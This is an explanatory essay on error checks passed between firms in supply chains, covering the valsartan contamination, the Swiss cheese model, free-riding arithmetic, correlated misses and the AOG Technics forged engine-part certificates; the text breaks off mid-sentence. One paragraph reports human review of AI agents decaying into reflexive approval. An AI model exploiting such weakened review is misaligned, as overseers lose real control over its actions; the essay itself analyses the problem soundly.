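# Human error checks along supply chains and the effects of removing them

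## How errors pass between firms and who catches them

A supply chain is the series of organisations that handle a product between its raw materials and its final user. Payments, prescriptions and legal documents also pass from one organisation to the next. Any organisation along the route can make an error, and any later one may catch it. Catching errors costs money, mostly in people's time, so firms regularly ask whether a particular check is worth keeping. The answer depends partly on what the other firms in the chain are doing, which the firm often does not know.

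A blood-pressure tablet is a simple example of a product with a supply chain. One company makes the active ingredient, the chemical that lowers blood pressure. A second company buys the ingredient and turns it into tablets, a wholesaler stores and delivers them, a pharmacist dispenses them and a patient takes them. Upstream means earlier in the chain and downstream means later, so the ingredient maker is upstream of the pharmacist.

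A checkpoint, or check, is a point at which someone or something examines an item and can stop it from moving on. A pharmacist who compares a bottle with the prescription and can refuse to hand it over is a check, but a driver who delivers sealed boxes is not. A check's miss rate is the share of the errors reaching it that it fails to catch, and its catch rate is one minus the miss rate. If a pharmacist receives 100 faulty packs and stops 80 of them, the miss rate is 20% and the catch rate is 80%. An escaped error is one that passes every check and reaches the final user.

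Miss rates are hard to measure. A pharmacist who finds one bad pack a year may be catching every bad pack or missing nine others, and the pharmacy's records would look the same either way. Miss rates also vary by type of error. A laboratory can catch nearly every batch of the wrong strength but miss every batch with a contaminant that nobody thought to test for.

### A contaminated ingredient

Something like this happened with valsartan, a common blood-pressure drug. In November 2011 Zhejiang Huahai Pharmaceutical, a Chinese company that makes the active ingredient, approved a new manufacturing process that it hoped would raise the yield and lower costs. The process also produced traces of NDMA, a probable human carcinogen. According to a warning letter from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), *Zhejiang Huahai Pharmaceutical MARCS-CMS 566685* (2018), Huahai had not properly assessed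 whether the new process could create toxic impurities. The FDA also found that Huahai's laboratory charts, which show each substance in a sample as a peak, had an unidentified peak about where NDMA would appear, in batches from as early as 2012. Huahai took the peak for noise and did not investigate further.

On 6 June 2018 a customer complained that its own test for leftover solvents had found an unknown peak in Huahai's valsartan, which turned out to be NDMA. Edney (2022), in the Bloomberg report *'Please pay attention'*, names Novartis as the buyer that detected the contamination that month and describes the testing as routine. But a Novartis spokesman told Reuters that the company's generics arm, Sandoz, found the NDMA during intensive testing, done because it was preparing to buy more valsartan (*Toxin at heart of drug recall shows holes in medical safety net*, Reuters, 2018, carried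 by Cyprus Mail). If the test was routine, an ordinary check on incoming goods worked, but if it was special, the ordinary check had presumably been missing the contaminant, and the discovery depended on one firm's purchasing plans.

Many other companies and regulators had been in a position to notice the contamination. More than 50 companies that made tablets from the tainted ingredient recalled products, according to Reuters. The FDA had inspected the site three times since 2010, and the provincial Chinese regulator had inspected Huahai's facilities ten times between January 2016 and June 2018. The European body that sets standards for medicines had approved the new process. None of them was looking for NDMA, and finding it reliably took a more sensitive method than drug companies normally used. An FDA spokeswoman told Edney that the agency would not have expected manufacturers to test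 for it at the time. That is a fair defence of the other buyers, but a weaker one for Huahai, because its own charts showed an unexplained peak.

### Three kinds of check

The people who might have stopped the valsartan were doing rather different jobs, and it helps to keep those jobs apart.

One check is a firm's review of its own work. US rules require every drug manufacturer to have a quality control unit with the authority to approve or reject ingredients, packaging and finished products (eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations). The unit must set acceptance criteria in advance (eCFR) and reject products that fail them. Staff who check their own firm's work know the process well and can stop an error before it reaches another firm. But they also tend to share the assumptions of the colleagues who made the error, and they work for managers who want the batch to ship. Such checks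 miss simple errors as well as obscure ones. Unichem Pharmaceuticals recalled a lot of a muscle relaxant because a bottle of meloxicam, a different drug, carried its label, according to a company announcement published by the FDA (2025).

A firm can also check what it receives. In August 2026 the California Board of Pharmacy (2026) passed on a recall that began when a customer received a carton of buprenorphine, an opioid, with a label for sildenafil, the drug in Viagra. The tablets inside were the right ones, but somebody had to open and inspect the delivery to find that out. An advantage of a receiving check is that the person doing it had no part in the error.

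The size of that advantage depends on what the receiver does. US rules require a drug maker to run at least one test confirming that each ingredient is what the label claims. For purity, strength and quality, the eCFR allows the maker to accept the supplier's report of analysis instead of testing. The FDA applies a similar rule to containers, which a manufacturer can release for use on the supplier's certificate and a visual identification. This is a sensible way to save on testing when the supplier is reliable. But Huahai's ingredient would have passed an identity test because it was valsartan, even though it contained NDMA averaging about 60 parts per million. A buyer who relied on Huahai's report for everything else had in effect no second check on purity.

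Finally, a later user may notice an error while doing something else. Express Scripts' *Cetirizine Recall Issued Due to Ranitidine Cross-Contamination* (2026) describes how, in 2026, a pharmacy technician saw red spots on tablets of cetirizine, an allergy medicine, while counting them out. The complaint exposed contamination with ranitidine, a stomach drug, during manufacturing. The technician's task was to count and dispense, and checks that happen as a by-product of other work are seldom listed as safeguards or budgeted for. A pharmacy that bought a counting machine could therefore remove this check without ever deciding to. The machine would count the tablets perfectly well, but it would not detect discoloured ones unless someone had built in a test for them.

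### Defence in depth and the Swiss cheese model

Every check misses something, so designers of dangerous systems use several successive safeguards so that no single failure is enough to cause harm. This approach is called defence in depth. A nuclear plant, for instance, has cooling equipment, automatic systems that respond to pressure and temperature, and sealed structures around the reactor.

The best-known picture of the idea is the Swiss cheese model, developed by James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester. Larouzee and Le Coze (2020), in *Good and bad reasons*, trace it to an evening in a pub in 1987, when Reason was working on a book about human error. John Wreathall, a nuclear engineer, drew overlapping planes on a paper napkin, and Reason added the holes. Rob Lee, an Australian air-safety official, suggested the comparison to cheese in the early 1990s.

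*Human error* (Reason, 2000) gives the best-known version of the Swiss cheese model, in which each safeguard is a slice and each weakness is a hole. The holes keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice normally does no harm, because the next slice is solid at that point. Harm occurs when holes in many slices line up for a moment and a hazard passes through them all. The glossary entry *Swiss Cheese Model* from AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare quality, uses surgery on the wrong side of the body as its example. The slices include the convention for marking left and right on scans, the surgeon's signature on the correct site when surgeon and patient first meet, and a review of the records in the operating room.

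Reason gave two sources for the holes. Active failures are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the patient or the system, such as slips, mistakes and breaches of procedure, and their effect on the safeguards is usually short-lived. Latent conditions are weaknesses that designers, managers and writers of procedures build in, often long before anything goes wrong. They include understaffing, poor equipment and alarms that nobody trusts. In the valsartan case, dismissing the peak as noise looks like an active failure. Approving a new process without a proper study of its impurities created a latent condition, which sat there for more than six years. (When Reason writes of "upstream" factors he means causes of this organisational sort, and not firms earlier in a supply chain.)

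A series of checks is most reassuring when the checks are independent, meaning that their misses are unrelated. Only then can one multiply their miss rates to find the share of errors that will escape. A common-cause failure occurs when several checks fail for one shared reason, such as reliance on the same document. Valsartan went through many checks, but buyers and inspectors were all looking for the impurities they expected, and nobody expected NDMA, so another dozen inspections of the same kind would probably have added very little.

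### What the critics say

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues that Reason's cheese model merely reinvents the domino model of H. W. Heinrich, whose 1931 book described an injury as the end of a fixed sequence in which each event, including the accident, causes the next. Hopkins (2023), in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, replies that the two models rest on opposite ideas of cause. In a row of dominoes, the fall of the first is sufficient to bring down the last. In Reason's model, the failure of one slice does not affect the next, which is expected to hold. Each failure is necessary for the accident, but none is sufficient. Sidney Dekker, another safety theorist, objects that studying past accidents cannot tell us the future. Hopkins makes a similar point in reply, that investigators don't need to predict the future and only need to find conditions without which the accident would not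 have happened, and then change them.

Hopkins seems right on the logic, but has a weaker answer to Leveson's other complaint, that the model assumes independent barriers. Hopkins accepts that barriers often depend on one another, and that the collapse of one sometimes brings down the rest, but says this is not the model's fault. That may be so, but the drawing shows separate slices, so people are likely to read the barriers as independent. When a tablet maker accepts its supplier's report instead of running a test, any error the supplier missed gets past the tablet maker too, so dominoes describe that pair of checks fairly well.

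Other critics complain that the model does not explain how the layers are connected, or how to find slices and holes in a real workplace. There is some evidence that users struggle with it. Larouzee and Le Coze describe a 2005 survey by Thomas Perneger of health professionals who were comfortable with the model. Only about half understood the arrow through the holes as a path towards an accident, and few chose adding a barrier as a way to improve safety. In the model's defence, Larouzee and Le Coze point out that critics usually look only at the simple drawing from 2000. Reason's earlier diagrams included connections, such as a direct path from management decisions to weakened defences. Reason also said he never meant it as a scientific model that an experiment could refute. It was valuable as a picture that people from different professions could share.

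A further objection to the Swiss cheese model is that its slices are static. Safeguard's *Pure reason*, a retrospective on Reason's work, reports that he once added a mouse nibbling at one of the layers, but describes the cheese as still a static image that could not show how safeguards wear away. A variant called the "hot cheese" model treats the layers as active, so that adding defences can add hazards. For example, a clerk who retypes an order to verify it may mistype it, and repeated false alarms teach people to ignore alarms. Reason's text allows for this, since he includes untrustworthy alarms and unworkable procedures among his latent conditions, but the drawing doesn't show it. This matters for any argument about removing checks, because some checks cause more errors than they catch, and removing those improves safety.

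### When each slice has a different owner

Reason and Wreathall built their model around a single productive organisation, with senior managers at one end and operators and safeguards at the other. The connections in Reason's fuller diagrams run between levels of that organisation. This is reasonable for a hospital or a power station, where somebody at the top can at least try to list all the safeguards, and a manager who wants to remove one can ask what the others do.

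A chain of firms has nobody in that position. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) comes closest to describing this. Jens Rasmussen, an industrial safety researcher at Denmark's Risø laboratory, traced the 1987 capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge to decisions by many different people. A shipyard had added equipment, truck companies routinely carried excess loads, and the ferry's managers had put the crew under time pressure. Each was trying to do its own work cheaply and well. None could see the state of all the defences against an accident, because it depended on decisions in other departments and organisations.

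Rasmussen also points out that where there are several layers of defence, breaching one of them has no immediate visible effect. In a supply chain, a firm that stops testing its deliveries will usually see nothing go wrong, and may conclude that the testing was a waste of money. Meanwhile, its own safety depends on whether other firms have kept up their defences. Rasmussen expected defences in such systems to decay over time wherever pressure to cut costs was dominant.

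Even when one firm catches an error, the rest of the supply chain may learn very little from it. In September 2016, well before the valsartan complaint, another customer told Huahai that two batches of an ingredient that had passed Huahai's own test contained too much of a probable carcinogen. According to the FDA, Huahai took the batches back, reprocessed them and released them to customers outside the United States, without finding out whether its other batches had the same problem. The customer had protected itself, but other buyers could benefit only if somebody told them about the problem or Huahai checked its other batches.

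Separate ownership also means that a firm can remove or weaken a check without asking anybody downstream. Buyers can try to prevent this by contract. *Valsartan*, a trade article on the contamination, recommends that they require suppliers to report process changes and perhaps seek approval first, but it warns that ingredient makers are seldom willing to disclose full details of their chemistry. Changes downstream are no easier to see. Dozens of tablet makers, and their patients, turned out to depend on a test in one customer's laboratory. The tablet makers had no say in whether the customer ran the test, and would have had no reason to notice if the customer had quietly dropped it in 2017.

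A firm that drops a check keeps all the savings, but part of any resulting loss is an external cost, one that falls on others. The firm may also check less because it expects others to check, which economists call free riding.

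## Why one firm's saving can cost the whole chain more

When a firm saves money by removing a check, the cost to everyone else depends on how many errors that check was keeping from the final user. That number depends on all the other checks in the chain, and it is easiest to calculate when the checks are independent.

### The multiplication rule

Suppose 100 of the 10,000 items in a batch are wrong, and four firms in turn each run one check with a miss rate of 0.2. The first firm misses 20 of the 100 errors. If the checks are independent, those 20 are no harder for the second firm to catch than any others, so it misses a fifth of them, which is 4. The third firm misses 0.8 on average and the fourth 0.16, so roughly one error escapes in every six batches.

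In general, if N errors enter the chain and the checks have miss rates m₁, m₂ and so on up to mₖ, the number that escape is

E = N × m₁ × m₂ × … × mₖ

Removing a check with miss rate m takes one factor out of the product, so it multiplies the escaped errors by 1/m. Here m is 0.2, so escaped errors rise fivefold, from 0.16 to 0.8. Removing a check that misses 1% of errors would multiply escaped errors by 100, while removing one that misses 90% would increase them by only 11%.

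The fivefold increase applies only to escaped errors. If the firms correct every error they catch, 99.9984% of items are right with four checks, 99.992% with three, and 99% with none. A manager who tracks the share of correct items would therefore see almost no change after dropping a check, even though complaints would rise fivefold. How much this rise matters depends on the harm each escaped error does.

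The number of errors a check catches is also a poor guide to its value. In this chain the first firm catches 80 errors per batch, the second 16, the third 3.2 and the fourth only 0.64. The fourth firm's check looks like the obvious one to cut. But removing any one of the four adds the same 0.64 escaped errors, because if the first firm stops checking, the other three catch 99.2 of the 100 errors between them. (Late catches can cost more, since a fault in an ingredient is more expensive to put right once somebody has pressed it into tablets. The example leaves that out.)

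### What the firm pays and what the chain pays

Now suppose that each escaped error costs $100,000, which the four firms split equally, and that each check costs $30,000 per batch.

| Checks left | Escaped errors | Total loss | Loss added by the latest removal | Share borne by the remover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.16 | $16,000 | | |
| 3 | 0.8 | $80,000 | $64,000 | $16,000 |
| 2 | 4 | $400,000 | $320,000 | $80,000 |
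| 1 | 20 | $2,000,000 | $1,600,000 | $400,000 |
| 0 | 100 | $10,000,000 | $8,000,000 | $2,000,000 |

The first firm to drop its check saves $30,000 and bears $16,000 of the extra loss, so it gains $14,000 per batch. The other three firms together bear $48,000, leaving the chain as a whole $34,000 worse off. A second firm that knew the first had dropped its check would keep its own, because dropping it would save $30,000 but cost $80,000. So if every firm is well informed, the chain settles at three checks, which is one too few but far from disastrous.

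A firm that bears a share s of the losses gains by dropping a check of cost c whenever the added loss is below c/s, but the chain gains only if the added loss is below c. In this example, removing the check benefits the firm and harms the chain when the added loss is between $30,000 and $120,000. Below $30,000, the check costs more than the losses it prevents, so removing it benefits the chain too. If ten firms split the losses instead of four, the upper figure would be $300,000, so longer chains leave more room for harmful savings.

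*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) applies similar reasoning to companies that deploy AI systems. Each company pays the full cost of verifying what its systems do, but much of the benefit goes to others through precedents, tools and shared knowledge about safety. In this model, companies verify too little whenever liability is imperfect, and in the limiting case they do not verify at all.

Assuming that the firms share losses equally is optimistic. If only the last firm bears the losses, the other three each save $30,000 by dropping their checks and lose nothing, whatever the other firms do. The last firm keeps its own check, which now catches 80 errors that would have cost it $8 million, but another 20 get through and cost it $2 million. It would gain by paying the others to resume checking. Restoring the three checks one at a time would save it $1.6 million, then $320,000, then $64,000,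 at a cost of $30,000 each. A contract could fix the problem if the last firm could verify that the others were doing the checks.

### Removals that nobody announces

The well-informed firm keeps its check because it knows that another check has gone. Suppose instead that all four firms review their checks at the same time, each wrongly believing that the other three will keep theirs. Each correctly calculates from that belief that dropping its check will save $30,000 and cost it $16,000, so all four drop them. All 100 errors then reach the users, causing a loss of $10 million. Each firm has saved $30,000, but its share of the loss is $2.5 million.

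The same thing can happen slowly. One firm drops its check without telling anyone, and a year later a second firm drops its own, assuming all the others are still in place. The second firm expects this to add $64,000 to the chain's losses per batch, but it adds $320,000. The firm's own share of that is $80,000, so it loses $50,000 per batch instead of gaining the $14,000 it expected.

Firms downstream of a removed check may notice the change. If the first firm stops checking, the second will find 80 errors per batch instead of its usual 16, and will notice the increase if it keeps a count. Firms upstream see no change, because they catch as many errors as before. If the last firm stops checking, only the users can tell, and they may take a while, because about 45% of batches still contain no escaped errors with three checks left. They will take longer if the harm is slow to appear, as with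 a carcinogen in a blood-pressure tablet.

The bombing of Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in December 1988 shows how such mistaken beliefs can combine. According to *Interdependent Security* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2004), terrorists checked in a bag containing a bomb in Malta, with an airline that had minimal security procedures. The bag was transferred to a Pan Am feeder flight at Frankfurt and then to flight 103 at Heathrow. Both airports had the means to inspect it, but neither did, because each assumed that somebody had inspected it at the point of origin.

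A firm can even lose a check without knowing it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which covers AI agents working across organisations, describes how human review weakens when agents produce more than people can examine. Reviewers come to trust the output, tire of repeated approval requests and start approving by reflex. This can go on for a long time before a failure reveals it. In the example, the miss rate rises from 0.2 towards 1 while the firm keeps paying its $30,000, and neither the firm nor its partners have any reason to revise their plans.

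### Total effort, weakest link and best shot

Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* offers a more general way to describe who does the checking and who leaves it to others. It separates three cases in which a system's reliability depends on the efforts of several parties. In the total-effort case, reliability depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, as the strength of a city wall depends on the work of all its builders. In the weakest-link case, it depends on the smallest effort, as when attackers can climb over the wall at its lowest point. In the best-shot case, it depends on the largest effort, as when a city has several walls and only the highest matters.

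Independent checks belong to the total-effort case, even though their miss rates multiply, because logarithms turn products into sums. Define the effort in a check as x = −ln m, the negative of the natural logarithm of its miss rate. A firm that does not check has a miss rate of 1 and an effort of 0, and a check with a miss rate of 0.2 has an effort of 1.61. The rule for escaped errors then becomes

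E = N × e^−(x₁ + x₂ + … + xₖ)

and only the sum matters. Four checks add up to 6.44, and 100 × e^−6.44 gives the familiar 0.16. Each further unit of effort removes the same proportion of the remaining errors, and so a smaller number of them. Varian's model needs diminishing returns of this sort.

In that model, each party gains some value v if the system works and pays c for each unit of effort. It adds effort only while the next unit is worth more to it than c, given what everyone else is doing. The party with the highest ratio of v to c wants the highest total effort. Once it has supplied that total, no other party gains from adding more, so that party supplies all the effort and the others free ride. The total is still too low, because the party supplying it ignores the benefit to the rest. Another party might also be able to check at lower cost but have less to lose.

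In the worked example, if the firms could buy any amount of checking at the same rate of $30,000 for 1.61 units, escaped errors would settle at about 0.75 per batch, while the best level for the chain is about 0.19. The ratio is four because each firm counts only a quarter of the loss. When n firms split the loss equally and the price of effort is constant, n times as many errors escape as would be best for the chain. When checks come only in whole units, as in the table, three firms check instead of one, but the number of escaped errors is similar, at 0.8 per batch.

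The model in *Managing Social Responsibility in Multitier Supply Chains* also predicts that one firm will do all the work or none will. It covers a buyer, its supplier and the supplier's own supplier, whose violations of social or environmental standards would harm all three. The buyer's best strategy is always one of three extremes: it works with the distant supplier directly, it leaves the job entirely to the firm in between, or neither makes any effort. Some kinds of pressure from consumers, campaigners and governments even lower the resulting standard. These results come from a model, not from observations of real chains, but they suggest that sharing supervision may be hard to sustain.

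Varian also considers parties that move in sequence, each seeing what the earlier ones have done. In the total-effort case, reliability is then the same as when they move together, or lower, because the first party can do nothing and leave the work to another that will find it worth doing. If two parties value reliability about equally, even the one that values it slightly more can do this. To get the most reliable outcome, Varian advises letting the party with the lower benefit-cost ratio go first. It will free ride, and the other party will then do all the work to its own higher standard.

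In the worked example, the firm that decides first drops its check and the other three keep theirs. This outcome depends on the other three knowing that the first firm has stopped checking. If they don't know, a second firm may drop its check too, and the first firm will then bear $80,000 of the damage. So a firm that shares in the losses has a selfish reason to announce that it has stopped checking. It may also have strong reasons to keep quiet, for instance if its customers think they are paying for the check.

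In the weakest-link case, by contrast, reliability depends on the least careful party. For example, one warm lorry can ruin a vaccine that must stay cold all the way to the clinic, however careful everyone else has been. Nobody gains by being more careful than the least careful party, so each matches the others, and the party with the lowest benefit-cost ratio sets the standard. If the parties are identical, Varian finds no shortfall, assuming they settle on the best of several possible outcomes. If their costs differ, reliability falls as the chain gets longer, because a longer chain is more likely to include a party for whom care is very expensive.

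The best-shot model applies when one check catches everything the others would catch and more. The detection of NDMA in valsartan was close to this, since one customer's test found what dozens of other firms had missed. Firms free ride as much as in the total-effort case, but this does less harm because a second, inferior test would add nothing.

When total effort is too low, Varian proposes fining the party that can check most cheaply, with the fine equal to everyone else's losses. A firm that had to pay the whole $64,000 for the first removal would keep its check. In the weakest-link case such a fine is not always enough, and a court has to set a standard of due care and charge whoever falls below it. Actual rules are often cruder; Britain's, for example, makes both banks pay for a payment fraud.

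### When other firms' neglect makes checking pointless

In all the total-effort examples, a firm has more reason to check when others stop. As checks disappear, the share of the added loss borne by the firm removing the next one rises from $16,000 to $80,000 to $400,000, so well-informed firms stop removing them fairly soon. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) describes a situation in which a firm has less reason to check when others stop.

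Two airlines each decide whether to screen the bags their own passengers check in. Neither screens bags transferred from the other. An airline that does not screen has a probability p = 0.1 of loading a bomb from its own check-in desks, and an airline whose partner does not screen has a probability q = 0.2 of receiving one by transfer. A bomb causes a loss L = 1,000, and a second bomb on the same aircraft adds nothing to the loss. Screening costs c = 95.

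If the other airline screens, an airline does too, because screening costs 95 and not screening carries an expected loss of 0.1 × 1,000 = 100. If the other airline does not screen, it is better off not screening either. Screening would cost 95 and leave an expected loss of 200 from transferred bags, a total of 295. Not screening carries an expected loss of 100 from its own bags, plus 200 from transfers in the 90% of cases where its own bags have not already destroyed the aircraft, a total of 280. One airline's failure to screen cuts the value of the other's screening from 100 to 80, because keeping a bomb out of the hold achieves less if another may arrive in a transferred bag.

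There are therefore two equilibria, meaning outcomes in which neither airline would gain by changing its choice alone. Either both airlines screen, at a cost of 95 each, or neither does, at a cost of 280 each. Both would prefer the first outcome, but an airline that expects the other not to screen will not screen either. Two equilibria exist whenever the cost of screening is between pL(1 − q) and pL, here 80 and 100. Adding more airlines changes this range little, because each bag can reach only one of them; with ten airlines, the lower limit rises to about 82.

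The figures depend on what q means. Kunreuther and Heal introduce it as the chance that a dangerous bag, once accepted, moves to another airline, but their calculations use it as the overall chance of receiving a bomb from an airline that does not screen. Under the first definition, the overall chance would be 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, the partner's neglect would reduce the value of screening only from 100 to 98, and both airlines would screen at a cost of 95. One airline's neglect could still lead the other to stop screening, but only within a very narrow range of costs. That range is wide only where the danger from other firms is large compared with the danger from a firm's own neglect.

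Two conditions determine which model fits a real chain. The first is whether a firm's check covers what arrives from others or only the firm's own contribution. The pharmacist who looks at every tablet protects patients from errors made anywhere upstream, and this protection is worth more when the upstream firms are careless. Heal and Kunreuther make the same point about El Al, which inspected transferred bags as well as its own. For such an airline, neglect elsewhere is a reason to screen, and there is only one equilibrium. The second condition is whether losses add up. If each escaped error costs another $100,000, a firm's check keeps its value however careless the others are. But if one scandal is enough to end a product's sales, a firm that makes one component carefully may gain little when the makers of other components are careless.

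Where the total-effort model applies, firms are likely to run some checks but too few, as long as they know what the others are doing. Where the baggage model applies, either all firms or none are likely to check, and a chain that looks sound may collapse after a few firms stop checking. The two cases also need different policies. In the baggage case, Heal and Kunreuther show that persuading a few firms to invest can lead all the rest to follow. In the worked example, by contrast, forcing the free-riding firm to resume its check would allow one of the other three to drop its own.

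### Checks that miss the same errors

So far every error has been equally hard to catch, but in practice some are harder than others. Suppose that each check misses half of the 100 errors at a rate of 0.38 and the other half at a rate of 0.02. The average miss rate is still 0.2, so any one check used alone still misses 20 errors. But four checks in a row now miss 50 × 0.38⁴ + 50 × 0.02⁴ = 1.04 errors, instead of 0.16. Nearly all of these are hard errors, because an error that one check misses is probably a hard one, which the next check is also more likely to miss.

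This idea goes back to *A theoretical basis for the analysis of redundant software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985). *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) proves a version of it for successive checks. If a check misses each type of error at its own rate, the probability that two applications of it both miss a randomly chosen error is the square of the average miss rate plus the variance of the miss rates across errors. Variance cannot be negative, so multiplying the average miss rates underestimates how many errors escape, unless every error is equally hard to catch. In this example the variance is 0.18², or 0.0324. Two checks therefore miss 0.04 + 0.0324 of the errors, so 7.24 escape instead of 4.

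Removing one of the four checks raises the number of escaped errors to 2.74, about 2.6 times as many, compared with 5 times as many under independence. But it adds 1.70 errors rather than 0.64, because the remaining checks miss hard errors more often than their average miss rate. The added loss is about $170,000, and the firm that removed its check bears a quarter of that, about $42,500, which is more than the $30,000 it saved. A firm that understood this pattern would therefore keep its check, and the free riding in the original example would disappear. A firm that wrongly assumed independence would estimate its share of the loss at $16,000 and drop the check.

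Overlap does not always make a check more valuable. If every check catches the same 80 errors and misses the same 20, then 20 errors escape whether there are four checks or one, and three of the four are a waste of money. Valsartan's buyers were in roughly this position with NDMA. Before removing a check, a firm needs to know how often that check stops errors that all the others would miss, and an average miss rate does not show this.

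Two different kinds of check can let fewer errors through than two independent checks would. Suppose the errors that are hard for the first check to catch are easy for the second, and vice versa. Each error then has a chance of 0.38 × 0.02 of passing both, and only 0.76 errors escape, slightly fewer than with three independent checks. Littlewood and colleagues state the general condition in terms of covariance, which measures whether the two miss rates rise and fall together across errors. If the covariance is negative, fewer errors escape than the multiplication rule predicts.

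Evidence from software suggests that separate protections are unlikely to fail independently, but that adding them still helps. In the 1980s John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of a program written separately and ran a million tests on them. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Systems that took a majority vote among three versions were still about ten times as reliable, on average, as single versions, though some trios were considerably less reliable than some single versions.

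### Can an extra check make things worse?

One objection to this arithmetic is that people check less carefully when they know somebody else is checking too. If so, removing a check might improve the remaining ones, and a chain with fewer checks could be safer.

Sagan (2004) made the best-known statement of the argument in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warning after the attacks of September 2001 that adding guards at nuclear sites could make them less secure. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* describes the three mechanisms. Adding guards raises the chance that one of them is working for the attackers, a common-cause failure. Guards may shirk because they expect others to act. Managers may overcompensate, taking greater risks because the extra protection makes them feel safe. In Ghaffarzadegan's computer simulation of these effects, infiltrators could make security worse as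 guards were added. Shirking mainly wasted effort and made the infiltration problem more severe. Overcompensation alone did not make the system backfire.

The harm from shirking depends on assumptions for which there is little data. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) describes Sagan's illustration, in which a lone guard is 75% effective and each added guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. If any one guard can stop an attack, security peaks at 84% with two guards and falls to zero with six. Bunn instead assumes that each added guard reduces the others' effectiveness by 15% of its current level. Security then reaches about 92% with five guards and declines only slowly after that. With a 5% reduction, it rises to nearly 100% and stays there for any plausible number of guards. Bunn also notes that guards who expect to be outgunned may run away,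 so extra colleagues could make each of them more effective. The collapse to zero comes from subtracting a fixed number of percentage points for each added guard, and there seems to be no good reason to prefer that assumption.

Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, derives how much people shirk instead of assuming it. Each member of a team watches for the same error and chooses a miss rate, and a lower rate takes more effort. If nobody finds the error, everyone receives the same punishment. Adding a member always makes the others less careful. The chance that everyone misses the error still falls if the marginal cost of care, meaning the extra effort needed for a slight further improvement, rises by more than 1% for every 1% cut in the miss rate. A little slackening then saves a lot of effort, so people slacken only a little. If the marginal cost rises by less than 1%, they slacken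 so much that the larger team misses the error more often.

The boundary at exactly 1% is Varian's total-effort case with a constant price per unit of effort, where total effort stays the same however many identical parties join. The two models are therefore consistent. Whether redundancy backfires depends on how steeply the cost of care rises, which few firms have measured.

Experiments show more directly how people behave. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024), people searched simulated mammograms for rare targets. Those working alone found 39.8% of them. If two such people missed targets independently, together they would find about 64%. Pairs in which neither person saw the other's results found 70.9%, with no sign of slacking. In a second experiment, the second inspectors saw marks supposedly left by a very reliable colleague.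 They spent less time on each image than the first inspectors (about 7.0 seconds against 8.9), but they were not significantly worse than people working alone at finding the targets their colleague had missed.

Other studies have found clearer losses. Cymek describes one in which people who checked a document after a highly reliable colleague spent less time on it and missed more errors. They did not reduce their effort after a less reliable colleague. In another, second checkers who had other tasks to do at the same time checked much less. In two studies of people monitoring an autopilot, pairs detected no more failures than individuals.

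A machine can have the same effect as a reliable colleague. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) had 42 students look for defects on circuit boards, either alone or after a robot that had already marked nearly 95% of the defects. Of the five defects that the robot missed, the students working after it missed 1.7 on average (34%), and those working alone missed 0.8 (16%). Both groups searched almost the whole of each board, so the students working after the robot were apparently paying less attention. The robot and a student together still did much better than a student alone. They missed an average of 1.7 of the 96 defects in the experiment, and a student working alone at a miss rate of 16% would have missed about 15.

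The objection is therefore strongest where checkers can vary their effort, know that someone reliable has already checked, and have other work waiting. It is weak for a laboratory test that follows a fixed procedure, or for a second reader who cannot see the first reader's answer. Even when people slacken, the second check usually helps, unless it introduces errors of its own.

A firm that uses this argument to justify removing its check is also assuming that the others will become much more careful. In the independent example, the three remaining firms would have to cut their miss rates from 0.20 to about 0.117 to keep the escaped errors at 0.16. They might achieve part of that reduction if they knew the check was gone. If the firm tells nobody, the others have no reason to be more careful, so the chain loses one check and the remaining checks don't improve.

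## Aviation: the forged engine-part certificates of AOG Technics

Between January 2019 and July 2023 AOG Technics, a small British parts broker, sold more than 60,000 aircraft engine parts with forged certificates. It sold them to airlines, repair shops and other brokers, so a part could pass through several companies that each had a chance to question it. The fraud continued until the Portuguese airline TAP asked an engine maker about one small component.

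### How a spare part reaches an engine

Engine makers sell spare parts to airlines, to the repair shops that overhaul the airlines' engines, and to brokers. Brokers hold parts in stock or find them on request, and they often sell to other brokers. A shop that needs forty bolts this week may buy them from whoever has them, so an airline can end up flying with parts from a company it has never heard of.

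A new engine part normally needs an Authorised Release Certificate. The fullest account of these certificates and the fraud is *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Picken* (Picken, 2026), by the judge who sentenced AOG's owner. Before a part leaves the maker, an approved inspector verifies it, completes the certificate and packs it with the part. The certificate records what the part is, that it conforms to the approved design, who signed for it and when. It has a tracking number, and the issuer must keep a copy so that others can verify the certificate later. Repair organisations issue similar certificates for parts they have overhauled.

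Nobody can see from a finished bolt whether the maker used the right alloy, so one inspector near the source checks it and everyone downstream relies on the certificate. This saves a great deal of repeated checking, and it works as long as the certificate is genuine and belongs to the part in the box.

Parts distributors, unlike makers and repairers, do not need a regulator's approval, Hepher, Insinna and Shepardson reported for Reuters in October 2023. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets standards for a voluntary scheme in which private accreditation bodies audit distributors.

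### How AOG made its certificates

Jose Zamora Yrala, AOG's sole director, ran the company from home. The only other people on the payroll were his then-wife, her brother and the family's nanny. Customers received emails from a "Quality Director" and a "Quality Manager", who seem never to have existed.

A procurement technician at TAP's maintenance division emailed Zamora copies of about 140 apparently genuine certificates between January 2019 and March 2020, according to Picken. Zamora altered some of the details and sent the certificates out with parts of unverified origin. From April 2020 he made his own certificates, using editable files from a graphic designer. He also forged shipping papers to make it look as though AOG had bought its parts directly from Safran. Most of AOG's parts were for the CFM56, an engine that powers many Boeing 737s and Airbus A320s. CFM International, a joint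 venture between Safran of France and GE Aerospace of the United States, makes the engine.

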